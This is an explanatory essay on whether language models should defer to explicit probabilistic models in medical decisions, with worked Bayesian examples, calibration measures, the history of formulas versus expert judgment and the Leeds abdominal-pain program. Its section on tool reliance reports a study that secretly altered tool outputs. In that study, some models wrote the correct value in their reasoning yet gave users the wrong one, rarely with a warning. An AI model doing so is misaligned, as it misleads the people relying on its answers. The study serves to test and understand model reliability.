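# Should language models defer to explicit probabilistic models in high-stakes decisions?

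## What it means to defer to a probabilistic model

A large language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that answers questions in prose. People increasingly ask these programs for judgments under uncertainty, such as what is wrong with a patient or how likely a borrower is to default. The program can judge the case itself, or it can defer to an explicit model. To defer is to pass the facts to a separate model, in which somebody has written down the variables, the numbers and the rule of calculation, and adopt its answer. Doctors have faced a similar choice since the early 1970s, when diagnostic programs first came into hospitals, which is why most of the evidence is medical.

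Suppose a woman comes to a regional hospital with an ovarian tumour. Her surgeon has to choose between a conservative operation, which is enough if the tumour is benign, and a much more extensive one, which suits a cancer. An ultrasound scan shows a suspicious feature, and a blood test result is raised. Given the notes, a language model might reply that cancer is about 60% likely and add a paragraph of reasons. This is end-to-end judgment, and nobody can point to the step that produced the 60%. If the language model instead defers to a probabilistic model, it extracts the two test results from the notes, and a few lines of arithmetic convert them into a probability of cancer.

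### Bayes' rule

The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of cancer before anyone looks at the findings, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a finding occurs in people with cancer as in people without it.

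The prior in this example is real, but the likelihood ratios are invented to keep the sums simple. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At hospitals without a specialist cancer unit, 10% of the patients had a malignant tumour, which gives prior odds of 1/9. Suppose the scan feature appears in 74% of malignant tumours and 12.3% of benign ones, a ratio of about 6, and the raised blood test is three times as common with cancer as without. The scan raises the odds from 1/9 to 6/9, a probability of 40%. The blood test then raises them to 18/9, a probability of 67%.

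A computer will not get that multiplication wrong. What it multiplies is another matter.

### Three faults

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the findings are independent given the diagnosis. Among women with cancer, a suspicious scan must not make a raised blood test more likely, and the same must hold among women without cancer. A calculation that assumes this for every finding is called naive Bayes. If there was no blood test and the second finding is just another doctor's write-up of the same scan, it adds no information, and the probability of cancer should stay at 40%. But if the program lists the write-up as a separate finding with a ratio of 3, naive Bayes gives 67%.

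People assume independence largely because they lack data. Studies often evaluate each test in isolation, as *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* points out, so they provide no figures for how two tests behave together. The assumption also does less damage than one might expect when the task is only to pick the most likely diagnosis, because the right diagnosis only has to rank first. Hand and Yu (2001), in *Idiot's Bayes*, reviewed the evidence behind the folklore that the simple rule that assumes independence often beats more sophisticated ones. But a decision about surgery requires the probability itself to be accurate.

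*Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract five clues from each of 719 medical exam questions. It then ranked the five possible diagnoses by naive Bayes, using counts of how often each clue and diagnosis appear near each other in a huge collection of text. For one patient with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, the clues included "muscle weakness", "diminished motor strength" and "difficulty climbing stairs". These describe nearly the same finding, but naive Bayes counts them as separate evidence. The method still chose the right disease. Across all the questions, however, it was overconfident. It gave a single diagnosis a probability above 99% on about a quarter of them, and was right on only 59% of those. Double counting is probably only part of the explanation, because word counts are also a crude substitute for clinical frequencies.

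A reading error occurs before any probability is calculated, so the explicit model can do everything correctly and still give the wrong answer. In the earlier example of the woman with only a scan result, suppose the language model records the suspicious feature as absent when it is present. The feature is absent in 26% of malignant tumours and 88% of benign ones, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.3. The odds of malignancy become 1/9 × 0.3, which gives a probability of about 3% instead of the correct 40%.

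A model can also have the wrong prior for the hospital where it is used. In the study that supplied the 10% prior, the figure at specialist oncology centres was 26%. A model built at such a centre and installed at the regional hospital would start this patient at 26%, then give 68% after the scan instead of 40%, and 86% after the blood test instead of 67%. All its estimates there will be too high, but the error won't be obvious in any single case.

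### Where the threshold comes from

Whether any of this matters to the patient depends on where the surgeon draws the line. The standard way of drawing it goes back to Pauker and Kassirer in 1975, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let B be the benefit of the extensive operation to a woman who has cancer, compared with not having it. Let H be the harm the same operation does to a woman whose tumour is benign. If the probability of cancer is p, the operation is worth doing on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The two sides are equal when

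p = 1 / (1 + B/H)

and that is the threshold. If missing a cancer and operating needlessly are equally bad, B equals H and the threshold is 50%. If missing a cancer is nine times worse, it is 10%.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless extensive operations for each cancer treated properly. When asked what they would accept, clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% (19 needless operations per cancer) to 40% (three for every two cancers). Thresholds vary even more across diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when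 it is not very probable, because it kills fast, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

Here is what each fault does to the decision at a threshold of 50% and at 10%.

| Fault | Correct probability | Model's output | Decision at 50% | Decision at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scan counted as two findings | 40% | 67% | Changes | Same |
| Scan misread as absent, no blood test | 40% | 3% | Same | Changes |
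| Scan misread as absent, blood test raised | 67% | 9% | Changes | Changes |
| Oncology-centre prior, scan only | 40% | 68% | Changes | Same |
| Oncology-centre prior, scan and blood test | 67% | 86% | Same | Same |

The harm done by an error in a probability depends on the decision threshold as well as the size of the error. Suppose a surgeon has only a scan to go on, and a misreading changes the probability from 40% to 3%. The error makes no difference if the surgeon operates at 50%, but if the proper threshold is 10%, the patient could die because she doesn't get the operation.

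A language model that accepts the explicit model's probability still needs a threshold from another source, because B and H depend on what the patient fears and what the hospital can do, and a model of tumour probabilities includes neither. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against using the formula where doctors define the disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot. The formula then counts the same harm twice, once as a probability and again as a loss.

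### Bayesian networks and causal models

A Bayesian network avoids double counting by recording in a graph which findings depend on which. Its nodes are variables such as diseases, risk factors and findings, and its arrows run from each variable to the ones that depend directly on it. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Once every variable is assigned a value, multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of that combination. A program can use these probabilities to calculate the posterior for any disease, given whatever findings the doctor has.

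Jones and Jones (2022), in *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy*, give a cardiac example of the problem. If a chest X-ray shows an enlarged left atrium, an echocardiogram showing the same thing adds a little evidence, because it is the more specific test, but much less than it would alone. If the echocardiogram came first, the X-ray adds almost nothing. One remedy is to add an intermediate node to the model. For the ovarian patient, the node would represent whether the feature is really there, and both write-ups of the scan would depend on it. If the write-ups always agree, the second doesn't change the probability, which stays at 40%.

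A finding with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs a table of 1,024 rows, one for each combination of causes. Most medical networks therefore use shortcuts such as the noisy-OR, which assumes that each cause produces the finding independently of the others. It needs only one number per cause, plus one for causes that the network leaves out.

The arrows in a Bayesian network have to represent the probabilities correctly, but they need not represent causes. A causal model also describes what would happen if somebody intervened. In some infections, for example, a fever comes before a rash without causing it. A network could properly use the fever to predict the rash, but reading an arrow from fever to rash as causal would falsely imply that lowering the fever prevents the rash. The difference matters whenever a prediction will guide treatment, because treatment is an intervention.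 Treatment can also make a model's predictions inaccurate even if they were accurate when it was built. If doctors act on a risk estimate and save the patients at highest risk, fewer of those patients die than the model predicted, and nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention.

### How to score a probability

Discrimination is how well a method ranks people who have the disease above people who do not. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order counts, so dividing every probability by 100 does not change the AUROC.

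A method is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Of all the patients given a 20% risk, for example, about 20% should turn out to have the disease. A method can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 new patients, it had a very good AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted. Calibration also worsens over time. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes the performance of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the real rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% when the real rate was 2.8%. Its ranking of patients showed no steady decline over that period. The problem is the same as with a prior from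 the wrong hospital, except that here the prior comes from an earlier time.

The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not, so lower is better. A forecast of 67% scores 0.11 if the tumour is malignant and 0.45 if it is benign. Stating the true probability gives the best score on average. The score also depends on how common the disease is. Giving every patient the base rate scores 0.25 when half of them are ill and 0.09 when a tenth are, so comparing Brier scores across different groups of patients is risky.

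Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. Forecasts are grouped into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and ECE is the average gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the result depends on the choice of bins, and that a method can bring its error close to zero by always forecasting the overall average, even though such forecasts are useless.

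None of these measures accounts for the harm caused by a mistake. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) recommend one that does, net benefit, which is the share of patients who are true positives minus the share who are false positives multiplied by the odds at the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX correctly flagged 414 of the 894 women and wrongly flagged 164, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving everyone the extensive operation has a net benefit of 0.43. The difference is small despite an AUROC of 0.91 because nearly half the women in this group had cancer, and missing a cancer is much worse than operating extensively on a woman who doesn't have it.

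### Four jobs for a language model

A language model can do any of four jobs in such a system, and some systems give it more than one.

A language model can judge alone, but it is then hard to know how far to trust its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the probabilities a model assigns internally to the words of its answer, the confidence it states ("I am 80% sure"), and hedging or refusal. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and poorly on another. They also found no calibration results in the public documentation for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though they present this as an illustration and not a full survey.

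A language model can read the case for an explicit model, turning prose into a list of findings. In *Counting Clues*, a language model did this and naive Bayes then chose the diagnosis, using counts taken from a body of text. Naive Bayes got 46.7% right, against 44.1% for a small language model trained on the same text. That small model is weak by today's standards, so the comparison is little evidence of how a current one would do. The more durable result is that accuracy depends on which language model extracts the findings. When Jia and colleagues swapped in a different one and changed nothing else, accuracy fell from 46.7% to 44.0%.

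A language model can supply the explicit model's numbers or structure, which would otherwise come from a panel of experts or a large set of patient records. In *ProbMedTOD*, Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash build a whole diagnostic network. It extracted symptoms and risk factors from a small set of patient notes, drew the arrows between them with the help of medical reference pages, and estimated the strength of every arrow. An error in one of these numbers is worse than a misread symptom in one respect, because it affects every later patient for whom that number matters.

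Lastly, the language model can write a probabilistic model as a program for the case at hand, run it and report the output. For the ovarian patient, that would take about four lines of code. The arithmetic is then exact and anyone can read the program, but the language model has chosen the variables, the numbers and the independence assumptions just for this patient, so nobody has tested the resulting probabilistic model.

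### Three strengths of deference

Deference comes in degrees, and philosophers described most of them before language models existed, when debating when a layperson should believe an expert. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies those arguments to people who rely on AI systems. The arguments carry over fairly well to a language model that relies on an explicit probabilistic model.

The strongest form of deference is always to accept the explicit model's output, which then replaces the language model's own reasons instead of being weighed against them. The argument for this policy is that if the explicit model has been right more often, any compromise between the two answers will do worse over many cases than the explicit model's answer alone. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) builds this policy into its design by giving the language model no access to the posterior.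 One objection is that the explicit model may lack information that the language model has. Lange adds that AI systems are opaque, so a user cannot tell what the system took into account. That objection is much weaker for an explicit model because it has a list of variables, and if the patient's biopsy result is not on the list, the model did not use it.

A weaker policy is to accept the explicit model's output unless a stated condition holds. Lange proposes four such conditions: the question lies outside the area where the system has been validated; there is evidence of bias or recurring error; a comparably reliable authority disagrees; or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange presents this as a version of weighing all the evidence, but a rule to defer except in specified cases is conditional acceptance. The last condition covers the broken-leg case, in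 which a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but the observer knows that the person has just broken a leg. This condition is also the most open to abuse. Almost any set of notes contains something that the explicit model leaves out, and if the language model decides for itself when the omission matters, it can end up judging alone.

*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) takes a formal definition of deference from earlier work by Dorst and colleagues. Roughly, an agent defers to an expert on some quantity if, for any threshold t, the agent's own estimate would be at least t after learning only that the expert's estimate is at least t. Because this condition applies only when the agent learns nothing else, an agent can meet it and still depart from the expert after learning something more.

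The weakest policy treats the model's output as one piece of evidence among others. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of statistical methods for using expert opinion, describes how to do this properly. The decision-maker estimates how likely the expert (here, the model) would be to state the number it did if the event occurs, and how likely if it does not. The decision-maker then uses the ratio of the two in Bayes' rule like any other likelihood ratio.

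Doing this carelessly brings back double counting. Suppose the language model has read the scan report and correctly arrived at 40%, and the explicit model gives 40% from the same report. The explicit model gives that figure exactly when the suspicious feature is present, so its output, taken in isolation, has a likelihood ratio of 6. A language model that treated the output as fresh evidence would multiply odds of 6/9 by 6 and arrive at 80%. The correct answer is still 40%, because the output adds no new information. To weigh the output correctly, the language model has to account for how much of that output rests on facts it has already used.

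Saley and colleagues tested this weakest policy. Their language models interviewed simulated patients, saw the network's probabilities update, and weighed them against the conversation before giving a diagnosis. The raw probabilities were badly overconfident. On one set of 882 synthetic patients, the Brier score for the network's top diagnosis was 0.39, worse than saying 50% every time. Making all the probabilities less extreme by a single factor, fitted on separate cases, lowered the score to 0.22. The network still helped a small language model, Qwen3 8B, whose first choice was right 37% of the time without it and 48% with it. The accuracy of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model that had built the network, fell from 70% to 67%. When the network was given the findings in the patient records directly, its own first choice was right only 38% of the time. The set-ups differ, so the figures are not strictly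 comparable, but always accepting this network's answer would almost certainly have made Gemini much less accurate.

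## Formulas against expert judgment, and when to override

Long before language models existed, psychologists argued about whether an expert who has seen a formula's prediction should be free to change it. The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed studies that compared clinicians' judgments about people with the results of putting the facts into an equation and accepting its answer. The equations nearly always did at least as well. By 1965 Meehl knew of only one study in which the clinicians had done better, and another psychologist, Lewis Goldberg, disputed that one.

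Later studies have also favoured formulas. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl looked for a field in which experts reliably do better and found none. They attributed the experts' few wins to chance and to having more data than the formula.

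Even a crude formula can work. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes studied equations that put the relevant variables on a common scale and add them up with equal or random weights. Each weight only needs the right sign, so that a higher test score counts in a student's favor. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in four of Dawes's comparisons, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The "imitation" column shows results for an equation fitted to the judges' predictions, and the regression column shows results for one fitted to real outcomes and tested on new cases.

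| What the judges predicted | Judges | Imitation of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

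Random weights beat the judges in every row. The 0.19 in the last row is based on only 23 students, but the other rows show the same pattern.

### Why formulas do better

An equation that imitates an expert's judgments usually predicts better than the expert. It contains no knowledge that the expert lacks, so its advantage must come from consistency. It gives the same answer to the same facts, while the expert's judgment shifts with context and irrelevant details.

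The other explanation is that formulas weight the variables better than experts do. An admissions officer has to compare an applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 to one with a score of 680 and an average of 3.7, and most officers don't know how either number is distributed or how well it predicts success. A regression estimates the weights from data on past students. But the success of random weights suggests that weighting matters less than it seems, at least for ranking people. If the variables are well chosen and their weights have the right signs, quite different weights put people in much the same order.

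Experts still have to choose those variables and record them. In one study Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but an equation using the features they had coded did. Dawes concluded that people are good at selecting and coding information but bad at combining it. That is an argument for a hybrid in which a language model extracts the variables from the notes and an explicit model combines them.

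These results don't show that a crude formula is good enough for the surgeon with the ovarian patient, who needs a probability and not just a ranking. Dawes defended correlation as a measure by arguing that most social choices involve picking the best few from a list. Adding up test scores with equal weights may do that well, but somebody has to fit the model to outcomes to get a probability.

### The broken leg

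Meehl's broken-leg case is the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the family doctor reports that the professor has broken a leg.

A 90% probability that the professor goes to the cinema is odds of 9 to 1. If a freshly broken leg is 200 times rarer among people who go to the cinema that night than among people who stay at home, the odds fall to 9 to 200, a probability of about 4%. A friend who would drive over to meet the professor only if the probability were above 50% should now stay at home. The figure of 200 is invented, but any figure of that order would lead to the same decision.

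The override is right because the formula has no variable for broken legs, we can estimate roughly how much a broken leg matters, and the new probability falls on the other side of the friend's threshold. If any of these conditions fails, the formula's answer should stand.

The ovarian patient is a harder case. Her scan puts her probability of cancer at 40%, or odds of 2/3, and her notes mention a risk factor that the explicit model leaves out. Dividing the threshold odds by the model's odds gives the likelihood ratio the new fact needs to change the decision. At a threshold of 50%, that is 1 ÷ (2/3), or 1.5, so a risk factor twice as common in women with cancer as in women with benign tumours would raise her probability to 57% and change the operation. At a threshold of 10%, she is already well above the threshold, and only a fact at least six times as common with benign tumours could bring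 her back below it.

Estimating the ratio is the step most likely to go wrong. If the ratio can only be narrowed to between 1.2 and 4, a surgeon with a threshold of 50% doesn't know whether to override, and should keep the model's answer or order another test. The ratio also has to measure only what the fact adds to the findings already in the model, or the override will reintroduce double counting.

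Good overrides are also rarer than experts tend to think. If a yes-or-no formula is right 80% of the time, an expert who reverses its answers at random will be wrong in 80% of those cases. To do no worse than the formula, the expert has to pick cases in which it is wrong at least half the time. The odds of an error are 1 to 4 before the expert considers other evidence, so the evidence that prompts an override has to be at least four times as common when the formula is wrong as when it is right. For a formula that is right 90% of the time, it has to be at least nine times as common.

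### When people were free to override

People often override formulas that they can't outperform. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using Goldberg's formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though no clinician had been shown to do better.

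The evidence for overriding a formula is more favourable in business forecasting. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where planners could adjust a computer's estimate of demand. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments helped most, small ones often did harm, and upward ones were much less likely to help than downward ones. The effect of size fits the broken-leg rule fairly well, since a planner who makes a large change probably knows something definite, such as a coming promotion, while one who makes a small change may have no specific reason for it. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model does the planner's job, but can revise the statistical forecast only through a restricted set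 of actions backed by evidence.

### Two kinds of expert

In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), the philosophers Bishop and Trout turn Meehl's findings into the principle that when a formula and an expert have the same evidence about a social question, the formula's predictions are at least as reliable as the expert's, and usually more reliable. This principle doesn't apply when a language model has the whole medical record and an explicit model has only two test results, because their evidence differs.

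The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two kinds of expert in *Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance* (2004). A "database expert" deserves deference because she knows more than you do, so you should adopt her probability. An "analyst expert" deserves it because she is better at judging what the evidence implies. You may know things that she does not, so you should adopt the probability she would give if she also had your evidence.

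For a language model that has read the record, an explicit model is mainly an analyst in Hall's sense. It uses fewer facts about this patient, but its numbers, if someone has fitted them properly, summarise what happened to thousands of earlier patients, and so give a better idea of what a suspicious scan implies. However, Hall's rule for analysts requires something the explicit model can't provide, because a model with two variables has no output that also takes account of a family history of cancer. The nearest substitute is to multiply the odds it gives by a likelihood ratio for the family history, which brings us back to the override rule.

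If a language model made up the explicit model's numbers, as Gemini did for the diagnostic network that Saley and colleagues tested, there is much less reason to treat the explicit model as an expert of either kind, because it adds only consistent arithmetic. But a fuller record does not always help whoever reads it. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when the data included a clinical interview.

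### Language models in the clinician's place

Meehl's findings about clinicians mostly hold for language models working from tables of patient measurements, even though the models have read far more than any clinician he studied. *TRIAGE* (2026) compared general language models with GRU-D, a neural network trained on patients' measurements over time. It scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards ranking the few patients who have the outcome above the many who don't. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, scored 7 points below GRU-D on one dataset and 47 points below it on another. A language model that the researchers trained on such records slightly outscored GRU-D on average, so GPT-5.1 probably did worse because it hadn't been fitted to the data. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) reports a similar gap for cancer survival. A conventional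 statistical method generally ranked patients better than the language models, though both were often badly calibrated.

Language models can be inconsistent too, because the wording of a prompt can change the answer. Tools do not necessarily fix this. According to *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), tools made language models more accurate on questions a program could answer, but also made comparisons between models depend more on the wording. The comparisons were most stable when the researchers supplied the tool's report directly instead of leaving the model to call the tool.

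Language models often accept a tool's output too readily. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave small language models a trained predictor that sorts research papers into 40 subjects. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, gave the predictor's answer at least 97.6% of the time. The tool could also return a score that flags its likely errors, but in 83% of cases the model made only one call, usually for the label. For papers linked by citation mostly to others on the same subject, looking up the linked papers' subjects would have been right 81% of the time, against 71% for the predictor. The prompt did tell the models to consult tools, which may have encouraged them to accept the output. The weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted it only about 60% of the time, and its overrides left it 12 to 28 percentage points less accurate than the tool.

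Newer models have a similar weakness. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, secretly altered the results that 14 language models got when they ran code to solve arithmetic problems. On problems that a model could solve without the tool, it still gave the altered number 33.5% of the time on average. The rate varied widely, with GPT-5.4 nano at 60% and Muse Glimmer 30B at 5%. Some models wrote the right value in their reasoning but still gave the user the wrong one, rarely with a warning.

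These tools were wrong, whereas Meehl's formula was sound but lacked one fact. A language model might well be better at finding a decisive fact in the notes than at detecting a calculation error. But an explicit model can also be wrong because of a reading error or an incorrect number, and a language model that accepts its output anyway provides little protection.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight language models keep on their own answer when a tool or a user proposes another. Bayes' rule gives the original odds full weight, but in arithmetic tests, nine language models behaved as if they had first raised those odds to a power between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer, which is odds of 9, and a tool's output has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. The correct result is odds of 3, or 75%. With a power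 of 0.4, the 9 shrinks to 2.4 before the update and the result is 45%, so the model switches answers when it should only have become less certain.

The same tendency can make good tools harmful. Kawada and Kellis found that identical evidence helped weaker models and hurt stronger ones. Similarly, the network built by Saley and colleagues helped Qwen and hurt Gemini. Language models were also most easily persuaded by wrong answers that they already found plausible. A language model that has supplied the numbers for an explicit model will probably be bad at spotting the resulting errors, because it made them itself.

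Some of this is fixable. Yang and colleagues found that instructing models to verify tool outputs made them adopt fewer wrong results, with little loss of accuracy when the tool was right. Showing models a track record may also help. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) gave language models ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, with one source 90% accurate and the other 50%, and asked which to bet on. Models from 2024 favoured the algorithm even when it was less accurate. GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5, given the same test in January 2026, were better at picking the more accurate predictor.

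It is easier to tell which predictor is better overall than to tell when it is wrong. Wang and Vemuri tried to find a rule for choosing between the trained predictor and the alternatives, using signs such as the predictor's confidence and whether a paper's neighbours indicated different subjects. Always accepting the predictor's answer was right 48% of the time, their best rule was right 54% of the time, and a perfect rule would have been right 66% of the time.

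## The Leeds program for acute abdominal pain

Between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, hospitals in Britain and abroad repeatedly tested one explicit model, a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, on real patients. *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026) traces the program to Tim de Dombal's team at the University of Leeds. In its first trial, it was right much more often than senior surgeons, but in a Scottish trial published in 1989, a similar program was right less often than the clinicians. Both programs used Bayes' rule, so the difference must come mainly from what people fed into it.

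Acute abdominal pain is abdominal pain that began within the past week and has no diagnosis yet. In about half of hospital patients with such pain, doctors never find a cause and the pain goes away. The most common dangerous cause is appendicitis. In *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) give a death rate of 0.3% if the appendix is intact and 1.7% if it has burst, so surgeons can't wait long. But if they operate on every doubtful case, many patients will have surgery they don't need.

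### From a paper form to a probability

A doctor first filled in a paper form with about 36 items, including the patient's age and sex, where the pain started, where it was now and what the examination showed. Somebody then typed the answers into a computer, which in the early days took up to 20 minutes to respond. The answers had to mean the same thing whoever wrote them, so the Leeds team checked how consistently clinicians interpreted each item, according to Hasman in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*. It dropped items they interpreted very differently and wrote exact definitions for the rest.

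The program used a table, compiled from past patients, of how often each symptom occurred with each disease. It considered seven diagnoses, including "non-specific abdominal pain", the label for pain without an identified cause. For each diagnosis, it multiplied the share of patients with the disease by the frequency of each answer on the form among people with that disease. It then divided each product by the sum of all seven, so that the probabilities added up to 100%. This is naive Bayes again, applied to seven possibilities instead of two.

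The table below gives a worked example for a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen and guarding (tensing of the abdominal muscles when a doctor presses on them). It leaves out the four rarest diagnoses. The shares of patients with each diagnosis come from the first Leeds trial, but the symptom frequencies are invented.

| Diagnosis | Share of patients | Pain in lower right | Guarding | Product | Probability |
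|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 28% | 75% | 60% | 0.126 | 84% |
| Non-specific pain | 49% | 30% | 15% | 0.022 | 15% |
| Inflamed gallbladder | 9% | 5% | 40% | 0.002 | 1% |

### The first trial

The team tested the program on 304 emergency patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds in 1971 and published the results the next year. The clinicians did not see its output. The program's most probable diagnosis matched the final one in 279 cases, or 91.8%. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 79.6% of cases. The registrars, the mid-level surgeons who had collected the data for the program, were right in 77.0%.

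A difference in caution can't explain the gap, because the program did better on both false alarms and missed cases. Surgeons who diagnose appendicitis readily will make more of the first but should make fewer of the second. The program diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with non-specific pain, while the senior clinicians did so in 27. It also recognised 84 of the 85 real cases, and the clinicians recognised 75.

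The team also calculated what would have happened to patients with one of these two conditions if the surgeons had always followed the program. The surgeons would have performed six needless operations and would not have delayed surgery for anyone with appendicitis. They actually performed more than twenty needless operations, and kept six patients with appendicitis under observation for over eight hours before deciding to operate.

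This comparison leaves out the patients whom the program could not diagnose. Eight had an urgent condition that was not on its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst or a perforated bowel cancer. Since the program's probabilities add up to 100% across the seven listed diagnoses, it could not have reached the right one whatever the clinicians entered. For two others, the clinicians could not agree on what to enter, so the program gave no answer. All ten count as failures in the 91.8% figure. But a missing answer does much less harm than a confident wrong one, and a surgeon who always accepted the program's answer would have endangered the eight patients whose conditions were not listed.

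The Leeds team did not want doctors to defer in that way. It compared the program to a stethoscope, which a doctor may disregard when the sounds conflict with everything else about the patient. The trial also did not establish whether the program's probabilities were well calibrated, because the team reported only the average probability given to the diagnosis that turned out to be right, which was 84.7%.

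### Counted and estimated frequencies

Counting symptoms in hundreds of patients is slow, so several researchers at the time proposed asking experienced doctors to estimate the frequencies instead. A companion trial in 1972 tested this shortcut on 472 patients. The team ran the program once with frequencies from 600 real cases and once with probabilities estimated by six clinicians. Hasman reports that the program did significantly worse with the clinicians' estimates, and that the team concluded it still needed large surveys of real patients. The patients and the calculation method were the same both times, so the drop in performance was due to errors in the clinicians' estimates.

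A plausible but wrong estimate can do a lot of damage. Suppose the clinicians think of guarding as a hallmark of appendicitis and put its frequency at 90%, when a count would give 60%. For the patient in the table, who has guarding, the error raises the probability of appendicitis only from 84% to 89%. For someone with pain in the same place but no guarding, it lowers the probability from 40% to 14%, because it makes the absence of guarding four times rarer in appendicitis than it is (10% instead of 40%). Experts who describe the textbook case can therefore produce a program that misses unusual cases, which are the ones where a doctor most needs help. A table covering 36 items and seven diagnoses contains at least 252 such numbers.

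The counted frequencies may have had an unfair advantage, because Liu and colleagues list this trial among those run at the hospital where the program was developed. Frequencies from Leeds patients should suit Leeds patients. The trial did not test whether they would also beat the clinicians' estimates in another city.

### Eight hospitals

By the 1980s the program ran on desktop computers and compared each new patient with records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, studied its use by more than 250 doctors at eight British hospitals. They followed 4,075 patients before the hospitals introduced the program and 12,662 afterwards.

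| Outcome | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after tests and consultation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Inflamed appendixes that had burst before removal | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Needless operations per year | 313 | 174 |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance, but the other differences are too large for that. The study can't rule out that something else improved in these hospitals between the two periods, though Adams and colleagues checked that the mix of patients had stayed similar. They also argued that randomising patients made little sense, because doctors learn from the system and then treat later patients differently even without it. That is a good argument against randomising patients, but a trial could still randomise doctors.

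At four of the hospitals, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups that received different parts of the system. Wong and colleagues call this a randomised trial, but Liu and colleagues classify it as a cohort study and criticise the pooling of results from hospitals that followed different protocols. "Cohort study" is the safer description because the original report does not mention random allocation.

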